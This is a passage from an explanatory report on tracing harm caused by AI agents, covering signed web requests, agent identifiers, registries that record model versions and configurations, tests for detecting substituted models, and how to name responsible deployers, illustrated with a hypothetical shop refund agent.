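Anyone can copy an identifier that is only a line of text, so a fraudster's agent could present the shop's identifier as its own. A digital signature prevents this. It uses two matching long numbers, a private key for making signatures and a public key for checking them.

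1. The shop registers its agent. Its software creates the two keys, keeps the private one secret and sends the public one to the registry. The registry checks who the shop is, issues an identifier and stores the public key in the entry.
2. The agent requests the courier's tracking page. The software around the model adds the identifier and the time, then uses the private key to compute a signature from the request.
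3. The courier's server fetches the public key for that identifier and checks the signature.
4. The server saves the identifier, the signature and the signed parts of the request.
5. After the flood, the courier looks up the identifier in the registry and finds whom to call.

The two calculations are:

signature = sign(private key, signed parts of the request)

check(public key, signed parts, signature) = valid or invalid

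If anybody changes a signed part, the check fails, and nobody can produce a valid signature in practice without the private key.

A valid signature shows only that somebody who held a key published at a particular web address signed the parts of the message it covers, according to *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the draft standard for signing web requests. Meunier and Major note that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. It also doesn't show that an AI model was involved, since an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent's identity too, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out.

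Tracing depends on which parts of a request the agent signs. Under the draft, an agent may sign little more than the name of the website it is contacting. Until that signature expires, anyone who has seen it can attach it to a different request to the same site. The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours, while Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, suggests about a minute. Suppose the agent asks the payment service to refund £40. If the signature covers only the service's name, an investigator who later finds a signed request for £4,000 can't be sure that the agent sent it. The draft lets agents sign the page they request and a code computed from the message's contents but requires neither, though an agent that moves money should sign both.

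To check an old signature, an investigator needs the public key that was in use at the time. Operators who follow the draft will remove expired keys from their published lists, so the right key might be gone three months after an incident. A registry should therefore keep every public key an agent has used, with its dates, just as it should keep old versions of the entry.

### Identifiers in use in 2026

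The most developed system is Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025 and Meunier and Major describe in their draft. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, adopted the draft on 1 September 2026.

Web Bot Auth needs no central registry. An operator publishes its public key at an address on its own web domain, and each signed request includes that address. The courier would therefore learn a domain, which might belong to a well-known company or to someone who bought it yesterday. A registry could link the request to a registered agent if it also recorded the address where the agent's keys are published. Cloudflare already asks operators to register that address before it counts their traffic as verified.

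*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, found only one that signed its requests, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. For 21, the survey found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.

More companies have since started signing their agents' requests. Google signs some of its agent's requests but calls this experimental and advises websites to keep relying mainly on network addresses. Rijo reported in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (2026) that Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October, without announcing it, and that few carried a signature by the end of that month. These reports don't give the share of all agent requests that are signed, which is needed to estimate how many acts can be traced.

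A signature may also identify the wrong party for tracing. Under the scheme in Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, an end user directs a "signed agent", but the platform running the agent signs its requests. Amazon's agent platform, for example, signs agents' web requests with its own key, though it plans to offer keys for individual customers. If the refund agent ran there, the courier could tell from the signature that the requests came from Amazon's agent platform, which a cloud company's network address would not show. The courier would still have to ask Amazon which customer was responsible.

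Other systems help people find an agent they want to work with. In Agent2Agent, a protocol Google introduced to let different companies' agents exchange tasks, each agent publishes an "agent card" listing its abilities and the address where it accepts requests. This is closer to an advertisement than to the card that Chan and colleagues proposed. Naming services let people and other agents look up such agents by name. One of them, the Agent Name Service, issues a certificate after an operator supplies a name, a version number and a web domain, and proves that it controls the domain. The operator doesn't have to disclose the underlying model or the agent's permissions.

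The courier has the reverse problem, because the agent found the courier. A naming service would help the courier only if the agent presented its certificate whenever it contacted someone else's website.

Large companies have also begun to give agents their own accounts in the systems that manage staff logins. Microsoft sells this as Entra Agent ID. An employer can then tell from its logs whether an agent or an employee took an action, but an outsider can't see those accounts. The US standards institute, NIST, asked for comments in February 2026 on how existing identity standards could apply to agents, mainly those that organisations use internally. Such work could make it easier for the shop to answer the courier's questions, but the courier would still need to know which shop to contact.

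### Entry, instance and session

An identifier can refer to a registry entry, an instance or a session. A session is one continuous piece of work, such as a single customer's case or a login.

| Level | Example | What it distinguishes |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | refunds-3 | This shop's refund agent from other shops' agents |
| Instance | refund-07 | One running copy from the other nineteen |
| Session | case 88123 | One piece of that copy's work from the rest |

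The courier needs only the entry to reach the shop. The harder cases show when the other two matter.

**An agent that starts sub-agents.** Suppose refund-07 starts a second agent to search the courier's website, and the second agent causes the flood. If the second agent carries the shop's entry identifier, the courier can still call the right shop. But the shop can't work out what set off the flood unless the second agent has its own instance identifier and a recorded link to refund-07.

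*IDs for AI Systems* proposes links between "ancestor" and "descendant" instances. These links matter most when the sub-agents run on several companies' systems, as in the scam-call scenario, where each company sees only its own part. The software that starts a sub-agent should record the link automatically. A user can still break the link by copying text from one instance into another by hand. And if a user assembles an agent from two companies' models, neither company can see the whole agent.

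The draft for signed web requests lets a second signer include the first signature in what it signs. This preserves evidence that both contributed to the request, but it doesn't show that the first agent authorised the second to act. Each sub-agent instance therefore needs an identifier and a link to its parent, although the link can stay in the deployer's log.

Some agents work inside a browser where their user is already logged in. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) warns that a website may be unable to tell such an agent from the customer. If the agent cancels the wrong insurance policy, the insurer can trace the cancellation to the customer's account, but its records don't show whether the customer or the agent made the cancellation.

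Because the person and the agent take turns using the browser, the session needs an instance identifier and a record of when the agent took control and when it handed control back. An identifier that stayed on whenever the browser was open would not show which of them had acted. Only the maker of the browser or the agent can add the identifier and record. As a fallback for services that can't detect agents at all, Loosemore suggests asking the customer to confirm anything consequential and sending a receipt. The receipt would give an investigator the time and content of the act, and the customer an early chance to say that it was a mistake.

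A thief who copies the shop's private key can make any agent look like the shop's. Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key. The shop can remove the key from its published list, but websites keep a copy of the list and may accept the key until they next refresh that copy. Copies last 24 hours in the draft's example, so if the shop removes the key at 2 p.m. and a website refreshed its copy at 1:59, that website could accept the thief's requests until 1:59 the next afternoon.

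Separate keys for each instance would limit the damage, because the shop could withdraw one key while the other nineteen copies kept working. The registry entry should keep the same identifier throughout, or the shop's history would be split in two. The registry should also record when the shop reported the theft, so that nobody blames the shop for everything signed afterwards. That date does not help with acts signed before the shop noticed. *IDs for AI Systems* advises against treating an identifier as conclusive evidence, since an innocent user may lack the expertise to show that the system got it wrong. The same caution applies when attackers hijack an agent without stealing its key, because the agent will sign their requests as usual.

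A large retailer might start a new, short-lived agent instance for every refund. At 5,000 refunds a day, that makes more than 1.8 million instances a year. The instances can all share one registry entry, as long as each includes its own number in its requests.

Without the instance number, a website attacked by one copy of an agent has to block every copy or none. Websites have a similar problem with consumer agents, since one company's service may act for millions of people. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes websites that see only the intermediary, not the user behind it. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports one answer, a "Hashed User ID", which is a code that lets a website act against one account behind a shared agent. For tracing, such a code could replace the instance number if the agent's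 operator can match it to an account. However, a code that stays the same for long also lets websites track people.

If an agent omits its identifier, no choice of level helps. Meunier and Major point out that a website can't learn anything about the sender from a missing signature. The sender may be a person, a harmless program or somebody with a reason to hide. Investigators must then rely on shared habits, as they did with the 2026 break-in attempts, or on "fingerprints", technical traits that may reveal which browsing agent was used but not who deployed it.

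### Whether only well-behaved agents will identify themselves

One objection is that fraudsters will leave the identifier off, so the system will trace only those with nothing to hide. Meunier and Major, who are designing the protocol, partly agree. They write that it "targets honest clients", and that nothing stops an agent from abandoning one address and setting up another.

The objection is weaker for accidents. The shop in the courier example didn't plan to take down the tracking page and had no reason to hide its agent beforehand. Losing a night's business to a misconfigured agent does about as much harm as losing it to an attack, so tracing only honest deployers would still be very useful.

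The usual answer to deliberate harm is that services can refuse agents that don't identify themselves. For requests that matter, Loosemore's rule is "No signature, no entry." *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that websites already block most agents, through a few intermediaries that enforce the rules for many sites. If those intermediaries began to admit agents with a registered identifier, the incentive to carry one could spread quickly. A presentation on agents at an IETF meeting argued similarly that websites want the customers that agents bring, but systems built to stop abuse treat all automation as suspect.

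But if a website blocks every agent, including those that sign their requests, operators do better by making their agents look like people, as six of the 30 agents in the index did. Blocking encourages operators to identify their agents only when identified agents get something in return, such as faster access. Partly for this reason, *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* argues for signed requests. Operators can currently prove their identity by owning a range of network addresses, but most small developers and researchers can't afford one, whereas anyone can sign a request.

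Fraudsters can sign requests just as easily. A service that accepts any valid signature will let in an agent whose operator bought a domain that morning. To prevent this, the service would have to require an identifier from a registry that had actually checked who the deployer was. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices but often did no checking. One study found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without. A registered deployer could also lend its identifier to someone else, but it would then be responsible for what the borrower did.

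Payment firms are in the best position to refuse agents, since they already have to know who their customers are and can decline a transaction. Visa's and Mastercard's schemes for agents' purchases use the same signing method as Web Bot Auth. Chan, Kolt and colleagues would start with large payments and with services for contacting people, such as telephone networks. The refund agent would probably face such a requirement at the payment service, and once its software could sign refunds, signing its requests to the courier would take almost no extra work.

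Open websites, such as the Medicare statistics portal and the courier's tracking page, have much less power because they serve anyone and can't demand identification from agents without a reliable way to tell them from people. They can limit how many requests an unidentified visitor makes, which *IDs for AI Systems* recommends instead of a ban. Such a limit might have stopped the flood of requests to the courier's page before anyone needed to trace it, although an attacker could spread the requests over many addresses.

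Strict rules would also hurt people who run agents on their own computers. They have no company to issue identifiers, and might have to switch to a large company's agent or lose access. The same paper suggests a free automated service that would issue identifiers to them, much as Let's Encrypt gives websites the certificates they need for secure connections. GitHub could then reasonably ask every automated account for an identifier. With that identifier, Shambaugh could have looked up who ran crabby-rathbun, unless its owner had registered the account as a human user's.

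## Recording the model and the configuration

The courier can use an identifier to find the refund agent's registry entry, but will learn little unless the entry records which model acted and how the shop had configured it. Either the model or the configuration can change while the product keeps its name.

### Why a name doesn't identify a model

OpenAI lets developers request a model called "chat-latest", which refers to whichever model ChatGPT is using at the time. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, this name was introduced on 5 May 2026, and OpenAI had updated the model behind it five times by 24 November. A registry entry with "chat-latest" in the model field could therefore refer to any of six versions. OpenAI recommends its other models for finished products, but a developer could still use "chat-latest" in one.

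A name like this is an alias, and it can be hard to find out which version it referred to in the past. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a developer asked when "gpt-4o" began to refer to the August 2024 version. One reply listed the version each alias currently refers to, but not the start dates.

A registry can't tell from a model's name alone whether it identifies one fixed version or is an alias that may later point to another. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated version, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" permanently identifies a single version. A registry that rejected every name without a date would reject both, even though the second is precise enough to record. The same model also has different names on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, so a search for everyone running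 a faulty version has to include all of its names.

A model's behavior can change while its exact name stays the same. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, without renaming either model. If the refund agent used one of them to judge photos of damaged parcels, it might have rejected a photo on the 24th that it would have accepted on the 26th. Anthropic promises never to change a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, under an existing identifier, but it does change the software that runs the model, including the safety filters and the way each word is selected.

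More than one model can also act within a single task. Some Claude models have safety filters that decline certain requests, and developers can have another Claude model answer instead, as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes. The filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, according to an Anthropic help page. If the shop had set up a fallback, the wording of a customer's email could determine which model handled the refund. The entry should list the fallback models, and the activity log should show which model answered. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, already records this for each answer, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. Inspect's automatic fallback works only on Anthropic's own service, so the same settings could produce an answer there and a refusal on Amazon's platform.

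*The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that nine of its 30 agents let customers choose among several companies' models. Agents from HubSpot, which sells business software, choose an OpenAI model automatically.

Deployers can also create models of their own. A shop might fine-tune a model by training it further on the shop's past refund decisions. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download a copy, alter it and run it privately. The developer may never learn that the copy exists.

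### What would identify a model

For a model that runs on another company's servers, the entry needs the exact version identifier, the company that serves the model, and the dates of use. A fine-tuned copy needs its own identifier as well as that of the model it came from.

If the deployer has the weights, the entry can also include their hash, the same kind of short code that reveals edits to a log. Two people who compute the same hash can be confident they have the same file.

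A hash can't show how similar two different files are. Many companies save memory by quantising a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits. The quantised copy may behave almost exactly like the original, but its hash is unrelated. A deployer could also disguise a well-known model by changing one digit in its weights. The entry should therefore name the original model, describe any alterations, and include a hash to verify the exact copy.

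A hash is less useful for closed models such as GPT and Claude, because customers never receive the weights. OpenAI could publish a hash, but the shop couldn't confirm that OpenAI's servers had used that file.

### Whether anyone can check the stated model

The shop might enter the wrong model because a supplier misled it. Many businesses buy access to models through a gateway, a company that resells many developers' models through one connection. The gateway could save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model without telling the shop.

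Asking a model what it is does not reliably identify it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open-weight models identity questions 500 times each. The models could give only general information, such as their family name and developer, and answered questions about technical details such as size correctly less than 5 percent of the time. The researchers could also make models misidentify themselves by instructing them that they were Meta's Llama.

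Tests based on a model's behaviour work better. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, collected answers to 55 questions from 24 models on their developers' own services. They trained software to recognise each model from features such as its accuracy and the length of its reasoning steps, then asked ten gateways the same questions five times each. The software recognised 97 percent of the GPT-5 answers that came directly from OpenAI. Nine gateways offered GPT-5. The software recognised more than 90 percent of the answers from four of them, but only 35 and 13 percent from two others. The researchers conclude that some gateways may be substituting models.

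Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined unofficial resellers that mainly serve people in countries where the developers don't sell access. They tested eight models from each of three resellers, and 11 of the 24 appeared to be a different model from the one advertised. One supposed GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. When the researchers tried their method on six services whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged services that supplied the advertised model 3 percent of the time and missed substitutions 5 percent of the time. With a 3 percent false-alarm rate, they would expect less than one false alarm on average if all 24 models were as advertised, so errors in the method probably don't explain all 11. But these resellers hide where their models come from, and a shop that buys directly from a developer faces much less risk.

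Small differences are much harder to detect. Cai and colleagues report that text classifiers could tell different companies' models apart about 98 percent of the time, but their accuracy in distinguishing original models from quantised copies was around 50 percent, no better than guessing.

A provider could also substitute only some of the answers. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for this that needs only the text of the answers and a copy of the advertised model's weights. The tester runs each answer through the advertised model to see how improbable that model finds each word. The surprise of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability, and each answer gets a score:

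z = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

An answer the advertised model could easily have written scores near zero. But honest providers use different settings, particularly for temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. So the test first finds the temperature at which the scores for the whole batch balance out around zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest provider's settings would normally produce.

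The test's false alarm rate never exceeded 7 percent on 26 honest services. The table shows how often the test detected a provider that had replaced 10 percent of a batch of 200 answers from Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model.

| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model in the same family | 83% | 99% |
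| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The previous release was the hardest substitute to detect. An out-of-date registry entry usually lists the version before or after the one the agent was running, so the test is unreliable for correcting version numbers, though it is good at detecting when a cheaper model has been substituted.

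An investigator could in principle run the test on saved logs, since it needs only the prompts and answers. But the test works on a batch of answers and can't establish which model wrote a particular one. Outsiders also can't apply it to GPT or Claude, because those models' weights are secret. Cai and colleagues say that comparing word probabilities supplied by the provider is a stronger method, but those probabilities aren't available for GPT-6 Astra.

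Cai and colleagues suggest that providers run models inside trusted execution environments, secure hardware that can certify which software it ran. Only the provider can set this up. Until this is common, a registry should show whether the evidence for each stated model is the deployer's statement, a report from the serving company, or a hardware certificate.

### Parts of a configuration

The same model can be harmless in one shop and costly in another because the shops configured it differently. The table gives an invented example for each part of the refund agent's configuration.

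| Part | A change that could cause harm | What to store in the registry |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The shop deletes "stop after three failed attempts" | Hash, with the text kept by the shop |
| Tools and their versions | The payment tool starts reading amounts in pounds instead of pence, so a £40 refund becomes £4,000 | Names and exact versions |
| Permissions | The refund limit rises from £50 to £5,000 | Content |
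| Memory | The agent saves a customer's false claim that managers allow double refunds | Pointer to dated copies kept by the shop |
| Surrounding software | An update removes a cap on repeated requests | Version and hash |
| Sampling settings | A higher temperature makes unusual decisions more common | Content |
| Safeguards | The shop turns off human approval for large refunds | Content, with a hash for sensitive details |

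The registry should store the content itself when people need to search for it. If a payment tool turns out to be faulty, somebody has to find every agent that uses it, and a hash of the tool list wouldn't show which agents those are. A hash is better for confidential text such as instructions. As with logs, an investigator can check the shop's copy against the hash if the shop has kept one. A pointer to the shop's own copies is more practical for memory, which may change with every conversation.

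Hashes don't hide short or predictable content. If the registry stored only the hash of a refund limit, anyone could compute the hashes of £1, £2, £3 and so on until one matched. The shop can prevent this by adding a long random string to the content before computing the hash and keeping the string for investigators.

Default settings are easy to overlook, but they can change between model versions. Reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before answering, defaulted to medium in GPT-5, none in GPT-5.1, and medium again in GPT-5.5. A shop that never touched the setting could have had its value change with each upgrade. The registry entry should give the value in use, even if the shop didn't choose it.

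An agent's tools can also change during a task. Since 30 October 2026, developers using OpenAI's service for running agents have been able to replace the tools in a session that has already started. Some of the new tools become available the next time the agent calls the model. An entry that lists only the tools available at the start could therefore omit the one that caused the damage. Each change needs a new configuration number in the log.

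A single company may not be able to fill in all these fields. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* observes that the platform and its customer build business agents together, and that neither can fully see what the other contributed. The shop knows its refund limit, but perhaps only the product's developer knows which version of the surrounding software was running. An entry would therefore need information from both.

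### Looking up a past version

Suppose the shop registers its refund agent on 2 March and changes it twice in the following two weeks. All times are in UTC.

| Settings | In force from | Entered in registry | Model version | After a failed request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 2 March, 09:00 | 2 March, 09:00 | A-1 | Try three times, then stop |
| 42 | 9 March, 15:00 | 10 March, 10:00 | A-1 | Keep trying |
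| 43 | 16 March, 11:00 | 16 March, 11:00 | A-2 | Try three times, then stop |

The flood of requests hits the courier at 02:14 on 12 March, and an investigator consults the registry on 20 March. The correct version is the one with the latest start time that isn't later than the incident:

version at time t = the version with the latest start time at or before t

This returns settings 42. The investigator can see that the shop had removed the limit on repeated attempts three days before the flood, and that the agent was running on model A-1.

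If the registry had overwritten its old entries, the investigator would find only settings 43, which have a limit of three attempts. The registry wouldn't show that the limit had been missing during the incident and that the shop had since restored it. The investigator might then conclude that this agent couldn't have sent thousands of requests, or that model A-2 had ignored its instructions, and warn other shops about a model that wasn't running that night.

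The registry also needs to record when it received each version, using its own clock. The shop entered settings 42 nineteen hours late, which is harmless here because the entry arrived before the flood. But if the shop had submitted a version on 18 March and claimed it had been in force on the 12th, the investigator would need to be able to see that it arrived after the incident.

Lookup by date has two other limits. A daily archive like the Dutch register's could miss a version that lasted only an afternoon. The shop may also update its twenty copies of the agent one at a time, so that two versions run at the same time. Investigators then need the configuration number in the log to tell which version acted.

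### How quickly entries go out of date

The cost of slow updates is easy to estimate if changes happen at random. Suppose an agent changes λ times a day on average, and the registry always shows the agent as it was d days ago. The entry is right only if nothing has changed in those d days, and the probability of that is:

P(entry is right) = e^(−λd)

The table applies the formula to three rates of change. The middle row uses the rate for "chat-latest", which OpenAI updated five times in 203 days.

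| Average time between changes | One-day lag | Seven-day lag | 30-day lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 87% | 37% | 1% |
| 41 days | 98% | 84% | 48% |
| One year | 99.7% | 98% | 92% |

Monthly updates might be good enough for a system that changes once a year, but they are nearly useless for an agent that changes every week. In the hypothetical tracing example, 329 of 1,000 harmful acts were traceable, assuming that entries were correct 87 percent of the time. With weekly changes and a 30-day lag, only about five of the 1,000 acts would be traceable.

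The rates at which an agent's parts change add up. If the instructions change once a week, the model every 41 days and the tools once a month, there are about 0.2 changes a day. After a seven-day lag, the whole entry would be right only about 25 percent of the time, although the model field alone would be right 84 percent of the time. Dating each field separately would therefore help.

The formula may overstate how accurate a registry is during incidents, because changes often cause them. If the shop removes the retry limit on Monday and the agent floods the courier with repeat requests that night, a registry with a seven-day lag will still list the old limit. An agent that has run unchanged for months is more likely to have a correct entry, but perhaps less likely to cause a new kind of accident.

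Late entries do less damage, however, if they include the true start date. An investigator who checks two months after the incident would find the right version even if the shop had submitted it 30 days late. The formula applies to an investigator who checks immediately, or to a registry that records only the date each entry arrives. But allowing 30 days means a shop could describe its configuration after learning of the harm, when it has a reason to misdescribe it. The software that applies a change could prevent this by sending the new version number and hashes to the registry at the same moment.

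### What agent catalogues record

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* is the most detailed public catalogue of agents. It has 45 fields for each of 30 products, including the model, tools, memory, approval requirements and protections against harmful actions. The index is based on public information. The companies were asked for corrections, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The index has no information for 227 of its 1,350 fields, and the gaps are worst in the safety fields, where 135 of 240 are empty.

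The AI Agent Index's *2025 Edition* is meant for studying the industry, and people can search its website by product or developer. It would be a poor tool for tracing an incident because it describes default settings and the most capable version a customer could easily set up, while an investigator needs the settings one customer chose. Its information also stops at the end of 2025, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2.

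Catalogues built for finding agents record even less about how the agents work. The version number in the Agent Name Service can stay the same when the underlying model changes, and an Agent2Agent card doesn't show what a particular deployer has allowed the agent to do. The scheme in *Who Governs the Machine?*, which ties identifiers to model versions and configurations, comes closest to what tracing requires, but it is still a proposal.

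### Which changes need a new version

A registry could require a new version only for important changes. This would keep the history short, but deployers would have to judge importance in advance and could easily get it wrong. Deleting a line about failed requests probably looked minor to the shop, and whoever changed Grok's instructions in 2025 presumably didn't foresee the result.

It would be safer to create a new version automatically whenever any part of the configuration other than memory changes. Software can detect these changes by comparing hashes, so the shop wouldn't have to fill in a form each time it corrected a spelling mistake in the instructions. The registry could ask for a short explanation only when the shop changed the model, tools, permissions or safeguards. Memory changes too often to create a new version each time, so the log should point to a dated copy of it instead.

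The shop can't report changes it doesn't know about. When OpenAI fixed the fault in GPT-6 Sol's image processing, the change affected every agent that used the model for images. The registry could keep one record for each model, with a dated list of changes from its developer, and link every agent's entry to it, so that thousands of deployers wouldn't have to enter the same change separately. OpenAI's changelog already supplies part of this list. Anthropic acknowledges that updates to its serving software can cause small differences in behaviour, so an investigator would need the dates of those updates too.

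### Why a re-run may give a different result

The agent might not repeat the act even if the registry has preserved the exact model and configuration. Randomness in the model's word choice is only part of the reason.

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) tested five open-weight models on a standard reference program and on five inference engines, which are programs that run a model and produce its answers. They kept the weights, prompts and hardware the same and had the models always choose the most probable word. One model scored 78 percent on school maths problems with the reference program but 62 percent with the engine Ollama. More than a quarter of the answers differed between the two.

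The engines have different default settings and round numbers differently. The rounding can change which of two almost equally likely words ranks higher. Because each word depends on the ones before it, a single difference can alter the rest of the answer. For an agent, the altered text might be the decision to retry a request.

Pape and colleagues usually got the same score when they repeated a test on the same engine, so recording the engine and its version should make a re-run more faithful. But they processed one request at a time, while a busy server processes many customers' requests together. When they grouped four requests, the results changed slightly on two engines. An investigator can't recreate the other requests a server was handling during an incident, so a re-run may still differ from the original.

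The model may also no longer be available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists when the company withdraws old models and services, including several image models on 1 December 2026. An investigator who needed one of them after that date would have to ask OpenAI whether it had kept a working copy. The courier's page is also no longer slow, so a realistic re-run would have to give the agent the replies saved in the log.

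Investigators should therefore repeat the test many times and count how often the act occurs. Suppose the refund agent retries endlessly in 30 of 100 runs with settings 42, but in none of 100 runs with settings 43. If the true rate with settings 43 were 3 percent or more, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 runs would be less than 5 percent. The difference between the two settings would be strong evidence that something in settings 42 caused the flood, even though 70 of the 100 runs with settings 42 went normally. Because the shop changed both the retry limit and the model when it introduced settings 43, investigators would have to test each change separately to find out which one mattered.

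## Recording who is responsible

Re-running the refund agent could show that the missing retry limit caused the flood, but not who removed the limit, who could have switched the agent off, or whom the courier should ask for compensation. The registry entry has to name the people and companies responsible, and legal definitions differ on who they are.

### Who counts as the deployer

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a deployer as any person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues instead use the term for the organisation that runs the system for its users. They note that deployers can form chains, in which one company runs a system for a second company, which modifies it and serves it to a user.

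A third definition, in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, says a deployer is a person doing business in Colorado who "deploys" a covered system, but the bill doesn't define "deploys". The bill covers only systems that materially influence important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a home or a loan, so the refund agent would have no deployer under it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

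The table applies the first two definitions to four cases.

| Case | Deployer under the AI Act | Deployer in *IDs for AI Systems* | Whom the entry should name |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop uses a refund agent that its supplier runs | The shop | The supplier | The shop |
| A platform hosts its customers' agents | Each customer | The platform | The customer, with the platform as host |
| A private person runs open-source software at home | Nobody | Nobody | That person |
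| A contractor runs an agent for a council | The council, the contractor or both | Probably the contractor | The council, with the contractor as operator |

Colorado's definition also leaves out private individuals, since they aren't doing business. The EU exception is also awkward when someone uses the same agent for work and personal tasks. A freelancer would seem to be a deployer when the agent sends invoices but not when it plans a holiday.

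The contractor is harder to classify. If the council sets the rules and can end the work, the agent seems to run under the council's authority. If the contractor sells a finished service and chooses the agent itself, it could reasonably count as a deployer too. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) raises a similar question about development. An organisation that has a system developed for it can count as the provider, but it's unclear how much control it must have over the work.

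For tracing, a better test of responsibility is who decided to use the agent for their own purposes and can decide to stop it. A private person can meet this test. A hosting platform usually doesn't, because it can cut an agent off but doesn't choose what the agent is for. The council meets it, but the contractor may be the only one able to switch the agent off at night, so the entry needs to name both.

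### The parties behind one agent

At least five parties can have a hand in the refund agent.

| Party | What it controls | How an investigator finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Company that trained the model | The model and its updates | From the exact model version in the entry |
| Company that built the agent | The surrounding software and default settings | From the product name and version in the entry |
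| Host | The computers, and often some of the logs | By name in the entry |
| Deployer | Whether the agent runs, and many of its settings | By name in the entry |
| User | The particular task | From the deployer's log |

The deployer's name matters most because the chain is much easier to follow from the deployer to the model company than the other way. The shop bought its agent from one company, which probably uses one or two model companies, so an investigator who starts at the shop has few companies to check at each step. An investigator who starts at the model company may have to search through thousands of agent builders, each with thousands of customers.

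The entry should name the shop's host directly, because the shop may not answer when the investigator asks who its host is, and that is when the courier most needs someone else to stop the agent. The entry shouldn't name the users. A large shop may have hundreds of them, and Chan and colleagues suggest that attaching a user's identity may be appropriate only where the stakes are high.

More than these five parties can be involved. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a "many-hands problem", in which no participant has a complete view of an agent's risks. It points out that the companies behind an agent's tools are often neither model providers nor system providers under the AI Act. The payment tool's maker might therefore have no direct duties under the Act, even if the tool misread pence as pounds. An investigator could still find the maker from the tool's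 name and version in the entry.

Legal labels can also change while the software stays the same. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that puts its own name on another company's high-risk system replaces that company as the system's provider, although a contract between them can allocate the duties differently. *Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that the distinction between provider and deployer no longer holds when a deployer builds an agent around an open-weight model and connects it to a live database. An entry should therefore record what each party does, such as "trained the model" or "runs the computers", rather than its legal label, which lawyers and courts can determine.

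### Making sure the named party can be found

A company number identifies a shop better than a trading name, which several shops may share. In Britain, Companies House gives each company a number that stays the same when the company changes its name. These numbers are unique only within one national register, so the entry also needs the country.

The Legal Entity Identifier, or LEI, is a 20-character code that works across borders. Banks and regulators adopted it after the 2008 financial crisis to identify the parties to financial trades. The last two characters are check digits, which let software catch most typing errors. Anyone can look up a code for free and see the organisation's legal name, address and, in many cases, parent company. But organisations must pay to renew their LEI records each year, and a small shop that doesn't trade in financial markets probably has no LEI. A registry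 could require the national number and add the LEI where one exists.

Private individuals have neither number. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues point out that linking an agent to a person doesn't require publishing the person's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only to authorised parties, for example for legal action. The courier would then learn only that a real person was behind the agent and how to reach them.

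None of these numbers helps the courier reach anyone at night. The entry also needs a contact that the registry has tested by sending a message and requiring a reply. The registry should repeat this test from time to time. The entry should also name an accountable person. Singapore's voluntary framework for AI agents advises organisations to tie agents to a human user or department that authorises their actions, according to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. People change jobs, so the entry should give the person's post, such as "head of customer service", as well as their name.

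The form of a sale determines what the registry must change. If a buyer purchases the shares in the company that owns the shop, the company and its number stay the same, and only the contacts may need updating. If the company sells the shop itself to another company, the agent gets a new deployer on the day of the sale. The entry must keep the old deployer and its dates, because that company will often still be responsible for the agent's earlier acts. It should also show which company now holds the old logs.

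A closed company may leave an agent running on a rented server with nobody in charge. A registry could catch this by regularly checking its entries against the official company register, then ask the host to stop any agent whose deployer no longer exists. The registry should keep the entry after the company closes, because closure doesn't always end a claim. A British court can usually restore a dissolved company to the company register within six years.

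### Recording what a user authorised

A registry entry shows who deployed an agent, but the deployer may have many users, each with different powers. For example, a shop might let its support manager approve refunds of up to £5,000 and a trainee only up to £50. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes ownership, which ties an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. That right expires on a set date, or earlier if the owner revokes it. The registry should record ownership and leave delegations to the log, since they can change with every task.

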